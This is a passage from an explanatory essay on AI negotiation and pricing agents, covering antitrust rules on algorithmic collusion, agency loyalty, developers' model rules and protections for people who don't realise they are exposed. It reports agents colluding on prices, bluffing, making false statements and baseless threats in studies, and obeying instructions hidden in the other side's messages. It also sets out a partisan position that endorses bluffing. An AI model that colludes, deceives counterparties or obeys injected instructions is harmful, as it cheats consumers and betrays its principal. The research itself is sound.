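Two state laws go further. Since December 2025, New York has prohibited landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several landlords, even if the data is public. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers all industries. If two or more businesses use a pricing tool that draws on competitors' data, the law forbids using it as part of a conspiracy or forcing anyone to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes it easier to sue under California's antitrust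 law, because plaintiffs no longer have to present facts at the outset that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

If two shops use the same language model to track each other's posted prices, the model might meet California's definition of a shared pricing tool. The shops would break the law only if they conspired or forced someone to follow the tool's pricing.

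### Why tacit collusion is usually lawful

The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids competitors to agree on prices, but a shop that sees a rival's price and decides not to undercut it has not made an agreement. European competition law also requires an agreement or some other form of coordination. One reason the law allows this behavior is that a remedy is hard to design, since a judge can order competitors to stop meeting but can hardly order a shop to ignore its competitor's public prices.

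The law tolerates collusion without communication partly because of a belief, which Calvano and colleagues discuss, that people rarely manage it. In early laboratory experiments, this tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four, though some later experiments found more of it. If four algorithms can get more than half of the extra profit that full collusion would bring, the law may be too lenient towards them.

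American cases so far have depended on finding an agreement among competitors. In one from 2015, poster sellers on Amazon had agreed on prices and then programmed their software to apply them. Cases are harder to judge when competitors use the same company's software. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel, with the software company as the hub, each customer's contract as a spoke, and an agreement among the customers as the rim. In December 2024, a court in Seattle allowed a price-fixing case against Yardi, another maker of rental software, to go ahead. Courts dismissed two similar cases about hotel software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels.

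In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech, Glad, the head of US criminal antitrust enforcement, applied this reasoning to language models. He warned that a model could be the hub of a conspiracy if two competitors give it confidential data about their prices, each knowing that its data will influence what the model recommends to the other. He also argued that a company's intent lies in the human decision to contribute to such a system and rely on it, whoever wrote the code. No court has yet tested criminal charges over this kind of pricing software, according to A&O Shearman.

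If one vending agent emails another to propose a minimum price, that looks like an ordinary cartel, and a court would probably ask what the owners knew. It is much harder to hold owners liable for agents like those Fish and colleagues tested. Two shop owners could use different companies' models, tell them only to maximise profit, share no data and still end up charging $1.79. Asking the model beforehand might not have warned them, since GPT-4 replied that it would not lead a seller to collude when Fish and colleagues asked.

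### Proposed reforms

Some proposals would restrict the data that pricing algorithms can use. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a 2024 US Senate bill that Congress did not pass, would have banned pricing algorithms that can facilitate collusion by using competitors' nonpublic data. According to the bill's summary, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024), it would also have increased transparency and given enforcers an audit tool. A ban on using nonpublic data would cover software like RealPage's, but not agents that collude by watching posted prices.

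Others propose testing the algorithms. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing algorithm and run it in a simulation of its industry, which was never possible with human managers. The forced price cut is one such test, although it can miss high prices that do not depend on punishment. *Learning to Charge More* describes a proposed statistical audit that would use the data an algorithm has collected to check whether its prices are plausibly non-collusive. Language models are harder to test because changing a few lines in their instructions can change their prices, so an auditor would need the exact instructions and notes the shop was using as well as the model.

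Changing how the algorithms learn may also reduce collusion. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* proposes a penalty in the Q-learning formula that makes collusive prices less rewarding. The right penalty depends on the market, so a regulator would have to estimate how customers respond to prices before setting it. A penalty that is too small would leave prices high, and firms would have little reason to adopt one that works.

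## What does an agent owe the other side?

Companies have equally little reason to make their agents go easy on the other side, because their own customers would lose money. If the man's agent had offered $250 for the bicycle, knowing that the seller would take about $200, it would have given away $45 of his money. He might not have minded, but the agent would have needed to ask him first, because otherwise it would have been generous to the seller at his expense.

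### What loyalty requires

Human agents face the same conflict, and the law mostly resolves it in the principal's favour. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Suppose the man had sent a friend to haggle. The friend could not take a secret payment from the seller, tell her the man would go up to $300, or work for her as well without the man's consent. The friend would also have to pass on facts the man would want to know, so if the seller mentioned that she would take $200, the friend would have to tell him, even if he wanted to be kind to her.

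Some occupations have stricter rules. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that Anthropic's researchers point to American stockbrokers, who must look for the best available price. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need a certificate comparable to a broker's licence and a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

An agent only has to follow lawful instructions, though. If the friend invented a rival bicycle for $190, he could be personally liable to the seller even if the man had told him to do it. The man can also allow him to be generous to her, in which case generosity isn't disloyal. But the friend has no general duty to get her a fair price.

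An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons who both consent to it, and it treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. If Muse sells a man's keyboard for too little, he cannot sue Muse for disloyalty, and his rights against Meta depend largely on the terms he accepted. The other side also loses the safeguard that the friend might refuse to lie because he could have to pay the damages himself. Software has no money to lose, so any restraint on it has to come from its developer or user.

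### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out how Anthropic's model should behave. Claude acts for its principals, who are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users, but it should still care about other people in a conversation. In a negotiation, this means being "honest and considerate toward the other party" but "without representing their interests". Claude should also be courteous to AI agents that are courteous to it, and may treat adversarial agents with suspicion.

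This is stricter about lying than the rules for American lawyers, since an honest agent could not falsely claim that the man cannot go above $210. The passage is less clear about whether Claude may stay silent. It probably can, because warning the woman about the estimate would come close to representing her interests, although a considerate person might warn her anyway. The passage also doesn't settle whether it is inconsiderate to work out her limit from remarks about her hallway, or what Claude should do with a message she meant for her sister.

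OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, is more general. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a new version on 29 October 2026, says models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The most basic of the new version's five values is being faithful to what people intend. The others are avoiding harm, honesty, support for human agency, and care.

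*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage of the Spec that applies to the $45. It warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out something the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what he would decide on reflection as his decision. An agent that thinks the man would rather not profit from the seller's deadline should therefore ask him before offering her more.

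The five values do not settle what the agent owes her. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, so the agent could not deny having an estimate if she asked. It is less clear whether the agent should volunteer the estimate. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose, and she would choose better if she knew the estimate. But a model that volunteered this information to every counterparty would often work against its user.

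Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which could determine what happens to the message for her sister. A lawyer would have to tell her about it, but private bicycle buyers have no such norm, so the answer depends on whose norms the agent adopts.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. The bicycle sale is a difficult case, because faithfulness to the man and care for the woman suggest different prices. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules are also defaults that users and developers can change. The online edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* covers only general-access models, so some of Anthropic's specialised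 models may not fully fit it.

### Anthropic asks the lawyers

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate for people. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes the company's question as how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. Colliander's summary of the story mentions haggling over goods, customer-service disputes and pay negotiations as possible uses. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

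Anthropic has reportedly considered having the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules. It is also weighing how often an agent should check with its principal during a negotiation, and how wary it should be of other AI agents without becoming paranoid. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), another summary of the story, adds that Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other.

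One rule for lawyers is a useful model for AI agents. Rule 4.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules forbids a lawyer to pretend to be neutral when dealing with someone who has no lawyer. If that person misunderstands the lawyer's role, the lawyer must try to correct the misunderstanding. An AI agent that followed this rule could not let the bicycle seller believe that she was chatting with the buyer himself. It would have to make clear that it was negotiating for him, but it could still offer her $205.

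The signed document would mainly solve the problem of the agent's loyalty to the man. If he agreed in writing that his agent would never bluff, he could not complain later that an honest answer had cost him money. But the woman would not sign anything, and what the agent owes her can hardly depend entirely on what the man chose.

### Do models follow such rules?

Checking with the principal more often may not make an agent behave better towards the other side. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, including the sale of a bicycle. In some runs the agent had only written instructions, while in others it could consult a user, played by another language model, who also had to approve the deal. They varied how much this user contributed and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the agents' conduct.

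| | Change in payout | Misbehaviour towards the other side | Misbehaviour towards the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | – | 2.6% of runs | – |
| User who only leaves decisions to the agent | −0.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| User who gives guidance only at the start | +7.0% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| User who takes part throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

Most of the misbehaviour towards the other side consisted of false statements about the negotiation, some of which were probably mistakes. For example, one agent wrote that the other side had raised its offer by $1,000 when the increase was $200. Baseless pressure, such as threatening to turn to buyers who did not exist, rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of runs. With an active user, Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved towards the other side in 12.9% of runs, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

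These rates leave out a common kind of bluff. Agents with an active user presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4% of runs, compared with 2.9% without a user. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Pan and colleagues count this as bargaining strategy, but it would violate a rule of honesty towards the other party.

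The user's presence may not have caused all of this. The comparison changed two things at once, because agents with a user had to ask for the preferences that other agents found in their instructions. Longer negotiations also gave agents more chances to misbehave, although length explained only about a third of the increase in misbehavior towards the other side. The experiment used no real people and did not test whether agents take advantage of an exposed position.

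The experiments in which one side knew the other's limit are less reassuring. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery sales, informed agents running on Claude averaged only about 1 out of 4 for honesty. Constantin reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic also accepts that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

### Three positions

Someone who takes loyalty literally would want the agent to do everything for the man that the law allows. He is relying on it, and any kindness to the seller costs him money. She could use an agent of her own. An agent that made concessions out of sympathy would also be easy to manipulate, since anyone could write that she needs money for an operation and the agent could not check. A fully partisan agent offers $205, bluffs that the man cannot go above $210, and uses the message the seller meant for her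 sister. It still may not invent a rival bicycle or accept an offer of $25 that is obviously a typing error.

The weak point is the phrase "within the law". Courts have not settled when software counts as knowing something, so the legal limits on staying silent and accepting mistaken offers could restrain the AI agent less than the friend. The seller's freedom to get her own agent also helps her little if she does not realise she needs one.

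A more moderate position requires honesty and basic consideration, which is close to what Anthropic asks of Claude. The agent may still offer $205 and keep its estimate to itself. If the seller asks about the estimate, the agent may decline to answer but may not deny having one. It also may not bluff about the man's limit or use her stressful week to hurry her.

Honesty can benefit principals as well. Suppose another buyer cannot pay more than $210. If sellers trust his agent, it can tell the woman his limit, and she accepts because she gains $10. If every agent bluffs, she may hold out for more and lose the sale. Lying also brought no measurable benefit in Pan and colleagues' experiment, where misbehaviour was essentially unrelated to payouts. Consideration is vaguer than honesty, since an agent could be polite throughout to the mother who needs money for her son's operation and still buy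 her $9,000 car for $5,100.

The third position adds a duty to correct obvious mistakes. If the seller types $25 instead of $250, or sends the buyer a message meant for her sister, the agent tells her. This requires no theory of fair prices, and the man loses only an accidental gain. Most people would want the same treatment for their own slips. Since the law already protects her from the typing error, the duty would matter most for misdirected messages. The agent would still have the $200 figure after telling her, but the man could start a fresh copy of the agent and give it the conversation without that message, which he could not do with the friend.

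It is hard to decide which mistakes the duty should cover. If it covers the seller's belief that nobody can work out her limit, the agent has to reveal its estimate in almost every negotiation with someone who doesn't know it has one. By the same logic, a buyer who recognises an undervalued photograph would have to tell its owner, which would remove much of the reward for expertise. Limiting the duty to typing errors and similar slips avoids this, but then all three positions allow the $205 offer.

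### When only some agents hold back

A developer that restrains its agents also has to compete with developers that do not. If one company's agents always offered the midpoint, its customers would pay $250 for bicycles that other people get for $205, and many would switch. The second and third positions require much less restraint, so developers may find them easier to keep under competition.

Project Swap gives a rough measure of how much people lose when their agents show restraint. Anthropic told half of the agents trading books for the project's 201 participants to be ruthless, and the other half to help make sure that everyone got a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing Anthropic's cheapest model with the stronger Opus improved results by six times as much. 凤凰网 reports that some cooperative agents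 deliberately accepted books their principals had ranked lower so that every agent could bring one home. Their principals' loss was small here, but it could be larger when strangers bargain over money.

Correcting the other side's obvious mistakes should cost little because such mistakes are rare. If one seller in 200 makes a mistake worth $45 to the buyer, a buyer whose agent always points it out loses about 22 cents per purchase on average, and few people would change agents over that amount.

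Honesty is more fragile because its benefit depends on what other agents do. Suppose an agent tells the bicycle seller that its principal cannot pay more than $210. She gains $10 if she accepts. If she demands $240 instead, an honest agent has to walk away, but a bluffing agent whose principal would pay $300 agrees, and she gains $40. If she cannot tell the two apart, she does better to demand $240 once more than a quarter of such claims are bluffs, and honest buyers with $210 then lose the bicycle. Below that level, she accepts $210 from everyone, so bluffers gain the most while most agents are still honest.

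## What would protect people who do not know they are exposed?

If an agent benefits from bluffing when most other agents are honest, nobody can count on the agent they meet to refrain from bluffing. Protection has to come from somewhere else, such as a person's own software, the platform or the law. The same questions apply to each proposal. Does it protect someone who takes no action because she doesn't know she needs to? How much does it reduce the number of deals or worsen service? Who has a reason to provide it?

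Ordinary haggling advice, such as "never mention a deadline," already fails to protect these people. It helps only a seller who knows that a deadline can be used against her, and the seller of the bicycle had to mention hers so that the man would know when to collect it.

### Hiding who is asking

Alavi and Nozari found that a shopping agent's questions reveal roughly what the shopper would pay. They propose three ways to hide the shopper. An anonymising intermediary would rewrite her description as a generic query, so that a graduate student's request for headphones to use in the library becomes a request for comfortable headphones. Profile rotation would present a different kind of shopper in each session. Pooling would send many people's requests through one channel, so that no shop could link a conversation to a particular customer.

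They tested none of these protections. The closest evidence comes from their agents with secret budgets, which asked generic questions and whose budgets were harder to infer. If a generic query had the same effect, it would protect the customer who would pay $500, but a shop would assume the $50 customer had twice her actual budget and might quote her a price she couldn't afford.

All three designs also make the agent less useful. For example, an agent that poses as an audiophile on a student's behalf spends the conversation asking about lossless codecs instead of what the student needs. A company that sells shopping agents has a reason to offer such protection and could switch it on by default, though it has less reason if it also serves the shops. The protection does not help the bicycle seller, because she writes her own messages.

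### Blurring the offers

Rani proposes limiting what offers reveal about a budget by randomising them enough to satisfy differential privacy, defined earlier. In its formula, ε limits how far the offers can shift the other side's odds between two similar budgets, and δ allows a small chance that they shift them further.

Say Alice's agent opens at $2,600 and then offers the amount halfway to her budget. That is $2,800 if her budget is $3,000 and $2,900 if it is $3,200, so the insurer can work out which budget she has from one offer. If the agent adds a random amount, chosen uniformly between minus $200 and plus $200, the offer falls between $2,600 and $3,000 with the smaller budget and between $2,700 and $3,100 with the larger one. Any offer from $2,700 to $3,000 is equally likely with either budget, so it leaves the insurer's odds unchanged. The offer lands in that range three times out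 of four. Otherwise it reveals which budget she has, so ε is 0 and δ is 0.25.

Rani uses noise drawn from a bell curve, with the largest noise in the early rounds and less as the deadline approaches. In simulations without the noise, prediction programs could estimate 82–83% of budgets to within about $300. With the noise, that share fell to 33–40%, and a program that had adapted to it did barely better than one that had not. The noise also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4% and made negotiations take about 1.4 times as long.

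Rani also reports a small gain in utility, measured as the final price as a share of the agent's budget, which rose from 89.0% to 90.8%. For a buyer, that increase is a loss. Alice would pay $54 more on a $3,000 budget. The simulation did not include an insurer that raised its price after guessing a budget, so it cannot show whether the privacy would save her more than $54.

The formal guarantee is also much weaker than the test results. Rani's formula gives the last offer alone an ε of 20 in the tested set-up, which would allow the odds to shift by a factor of nearly 500 million. The proof assumes the agent caps its offers at some public figure, but the tested agent capped them at its actual budget. An insurer that negotiated with Alice every year could also combine what it learned each time.

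### Taking the haggling out

If everyone faces the same posted price, knowing one person's limit is useless. This protects even people who have never thought about the problem, without requiring any skill.

Posted prices prevent some worthwhile deals. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* that the best posted price always achieves at least 73.8% of the greatest possible welfare. Welfare here includes the value of items that stay with their owners, so the guaranteed share of the gains from trading is lower. If the possible gains are as large as what the items are already worth to their owners, the best price secures at least 54% of them. The guarantee falls to 36% if the possible gains are a tenth as large, and to 26% if they are a hundredth as large.

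The table compares four procedures in the bicycle market from the earlier calculation, where each side's limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $400. This market is less severe than the worst case. The comparison assumes that the seller never suspects that the buyer knows her limit, so she behaves the same way whether or not he knows it.

| Procedure | Her average gain, limit private | Her average gain, limit exposed | Total gain, limit private | Total gain, limit exposed |
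|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price of $200 | $25 | $25 | $50 | $50 |
| Sealed offers, trade at the midpoint | $28 | $22 | $56 | $64 |
| Buyer makes one final offer | $17 | $0 | $50 | $67 |
| Honest mediation at the midpoint | $33 | $33 | $67 | $67 |

Sealed offers protect her fairly well because she can't reveal anything by haggling. A buyer who knows her minimum can predict what she will write and match it, but he still has to pay that price. The $22 depends on her asking for more than her minimum, though. If she trustingly writes her minimum of $200, he writes $200 too, and she gains nothing.

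A posted price can also be bad for a particular person. At $200, the woman with the bicycle would gain nothing, since that is exactly her limit, but at least whoever set the price would not have known about Friday.

Shops already have a reason to post fixed prices, because haggling takes time. A second-hand platform that earns commissions has less reason to do so, since fixed prices lose sales. The prices Meta suggests on Facebook Marketplace are not binding, so a buyer's agent can still offer less.

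### A mediator that sees both limits

A trusted third party could use both sides' limits without revealing them to the other side. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models in 30 barter markets. In one version, two agents negotiated directly, each for its own benefit. In the other, a third copy of the same model proposed an exchange that would maximise their combined gains, and the exchange went ahead only if both agents privately accepted.

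With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum. With only rankings or no information about values, the agents did better negotiating directly, probably because they could learn from each other. When they negotiated directly, all four models did better with rankings than with exact values. Exact information therefore seems safer with a mediator than with the negotiators, although the experiment changed the goal and the rules as well as who held the information.

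The result is hard to apply to the bicycle sale. Any price from $200 to $300 produces the same total gain of $100, so the mediator also needs a rule for dividing it. It has to learn each side's limit too, whereas Erdogan and colleagues supplied the true values. Suppose it proposes the midpoint of the two reported limits, and the woman honestly reports $200. If the man's agent has already worked out her limit, it reports $210, and the mediator proposes $205, the price she got without a mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out a general fix that gives both sides a reason to report honestly and still completes every worthwhile deal.

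A platform could compare the two limits and announce only whether a deal is possible. Both sides would avoid pointless haggling, and neither would learn the other's limit. Erdogan and colleagues compared this with telling both agents both limits. In four-message negotiations, GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal 70% of the time when they knew only that one was possible and 93% of the time when they knew the exact limits. But their deals were far more even without the exact limits, with a balance score of 0.84 compared with 0.24. This advantage was not general, since with six messages, seven of the ten models had better overall scores when they knew the exact limits.

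The yes-or-no answer would also need protection against probing. A buyer's agent that could keep submitting false limits would need at most nine answers to find a seller's minimum between $0 and $400 to the nearest dollar. To prevent this, the platform would have to accept only one figure per buyer for each item and hold the buyer to it.

A platform that earns commissions has a reason to offer either service, since both should save deals. It would also hold both sides' limits, and users would have to trust it not to sell this information or favour one side.

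### Proving restraint

A shop could try to prove that it treats customers fairly, but Xie shows that what it proves matters. One of Xie's numerical examples can be put into dollars using a mattress that is equally likely to be worth $300 or $900 to a customer. The shop's data indicate the correct value 78% of the time, and her buying agent's information does so 72% of the time.

Her agent's information indicates a value of $300, so the agent estimates that the mattress is worth $468 to her on average. It is instructed to keep a fifth of the value for her, so it will pay up to $374. The shop then proves that its own data indicate $900. Using Bayes' rule, the agent raises its average to $648 and will now pay up to $518. The proof is genuine, and the mattress may well suit her. But if the shop would otherwise have sold it to her for $374, the proof's only effect is to make her pay up to $144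 more.

The shop could instead prove that it followed a restrained pricing rule, such as never charging more than 80% of what its software estimates the mattress is worth to her. This proof would give her agent no reason to value the mattress more highly, and it would rule out prices that break the rule. It would not show that the estimate is right, and it would not show that 80% is fair, since a shop could prove just as rigorously that it always charges 95% of its estimate.

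Such proof can pay for itself. In another of Xie's examples, a shop without it prices as aggressively as it can, and customers respond by giving their agents strict demands. With proof, the shop holds back, customers relax their demands, and the shop's earnings rise by 29% before the cost of the proof. Xie chose these numbers to show that this can happen, so they are little guide to how often it would. In general, shops provide too little proof of restraint, because customers and other sellers get part of the benefit. Shops may provide too much proof that customers value the goods, since that supports higher prices.

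An ordinary audit is cheaper. It checks a sample of prices afterwards, so it can deter a shop from breaking its rule but cannot stop a particular overcharge. A list price shows only the most a customer could be charged, not which data determined the customer's discount.

Someone who doesn't know that a shop is assessing her will not ask for proof, but a marketplace could ask on everyone's behalf. Reputation is a weaker substitute. In Xie's model, a shop that expects repeat business and can't start again under a new name avoids excessive offers because the customer's agent remembers them, but an unaware customer has nothing to remember. Xie also warns that a shop could predict which customers forgive quickly and target them.

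### An agent for everyone

The bicycle seller could have an agent do much of this for her. It could delay its replies, look for a second bidder and ask for proof. If her platform gave every user an agent, she could have this protection without knowing that she was exposed.

A person's own agent would have to be a good one, though, because a careless agent could expose her more than her own messages would. In Liu's tests, 48% of all agreements broke at least one duty to the client, such as keeping her secrets or getting her approval. The share ranged from 18% to 96% depending on the model. When the other side hid an instruction in its message, models obeyed it in 5% to 57% of cases. A simple program written with knowledge of how the tests worked got the right outcome without breaking these duties 92% of the time, so the tests were not impossibly hard. Liu tried to fix the problem on one model,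 but neither better instructions nor a software guard helped much.

Sellers may also refuse to deal with agents. Amazon obtained a preliminary court order against the shopping agent of Perplexity, an AI search company, but an American appeals court lifted it in August 2026, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)). The court thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer-hacking law (Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*) because the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo (2026), *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). In September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

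Even when an agent is allowed onto a shop's site, the ruling does not require the shop to bargain with it or quote it the price a human would get. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, interviews Zach Shefska, whose company CarEdge sells AI negotiation to car buyers. Shefska accepts that a dealer may check whether an agent is authorised, but thinks a dealer who would give a human shopper a written price should need a compelling operational or security reason to withhold it from her agent.

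Shefska has an obvious interest in the answer. He makes a commercial case to dealers for welcoming agents, telling them that the customer behind one may already have set a budget, picked her preferred models and authorised the agent to negotiate. But these facts would give a dealer equally good reason not to offer her a discount.

Standards for identifying agents are only just emerging. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Sierra, Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart are behind the Personal Agent Protocol, and that Stripe and Shopify also use a rival standard run by Visa. The protocol's website describes it as a middle way between blocking agents and letting them do anything their users can. For instance, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms but require the user's approval for a booking.

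The protocol's first draft lets an agent ask basic questions as a guest and sign in only if a task needs the customer's account, according to the independent tracker poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026). If shops quote prices to guests, an agent could check whether signing in changes the price. But a question asked before signing in and an order changed afterwards count as the same visit, so a shop might be able to link the guest's questions to the customer's name. Customers can currently choose only between read-only and write access, and neither setting controls what a shop may infer. Finer limits are planned.

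### Testing agents and limiting what they use

Regulators, platforms and consumer groups can test an agent without involving its counterparties, so they can protect people who take no action themselves. A tester could pose as two kinds of bicycle seller, identical except that one mentions having to move on Friday. If an agent's offers to similar sellers have a standard deviation of $30, about 36 conversations of each kind would be enough to detect a $20 gap in average offers four times out of five. The tester doesn't need to see the agent's code or know whether it explicitly estimated the seller's bargaining position.

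Deciding what to forbid is harder than detecting it. Bans on particular types of data suit browsing histories better than conversations because, as Alavi and Nozari point out, rules about disclosed data cannot cover information spread across a shopper's questions and reactions. A buyer's agent also could not ignore Friday, since it has to arrange the collection.

One way around this is to have one program read the messages and arrange the collection, and another set the price using only the bicycle's condition and recent sale prices. Proof of which inputs a program used, one kind of evidence Xie describes, could confirm the separation. The man would lose the $45 his agent's inference was worth to him, and some worthwhile deals would fail because the pricing program would lack the information that would justify a higher offer.

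A limit on the price itself is easier to check. In Dubé and Misra's study of ZipRecruiter, a cap of $499 removed most of the harm from personalised prices, whereas giving the company less data sometimes made customers worse off. For purchases from private sellers, a rule might forbid agents from offering more than 20% below the usual market price. That would stop the $5,100 offer for the mother's $9,000 car, but not a $205 offer for a bicycle that usually sells for $250. The rule could also leave the mother without a buyer on the night she needs the money, if nobody will pay $7,200.

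A developer that adopted such limits alone could lose users, but a law or platform rule that binds every agent removes that disadvantage. A regulator could not inspect every private buyer, but many of them use agents from the same few companies, so a test of Muse applies to everyone who bargains through it.
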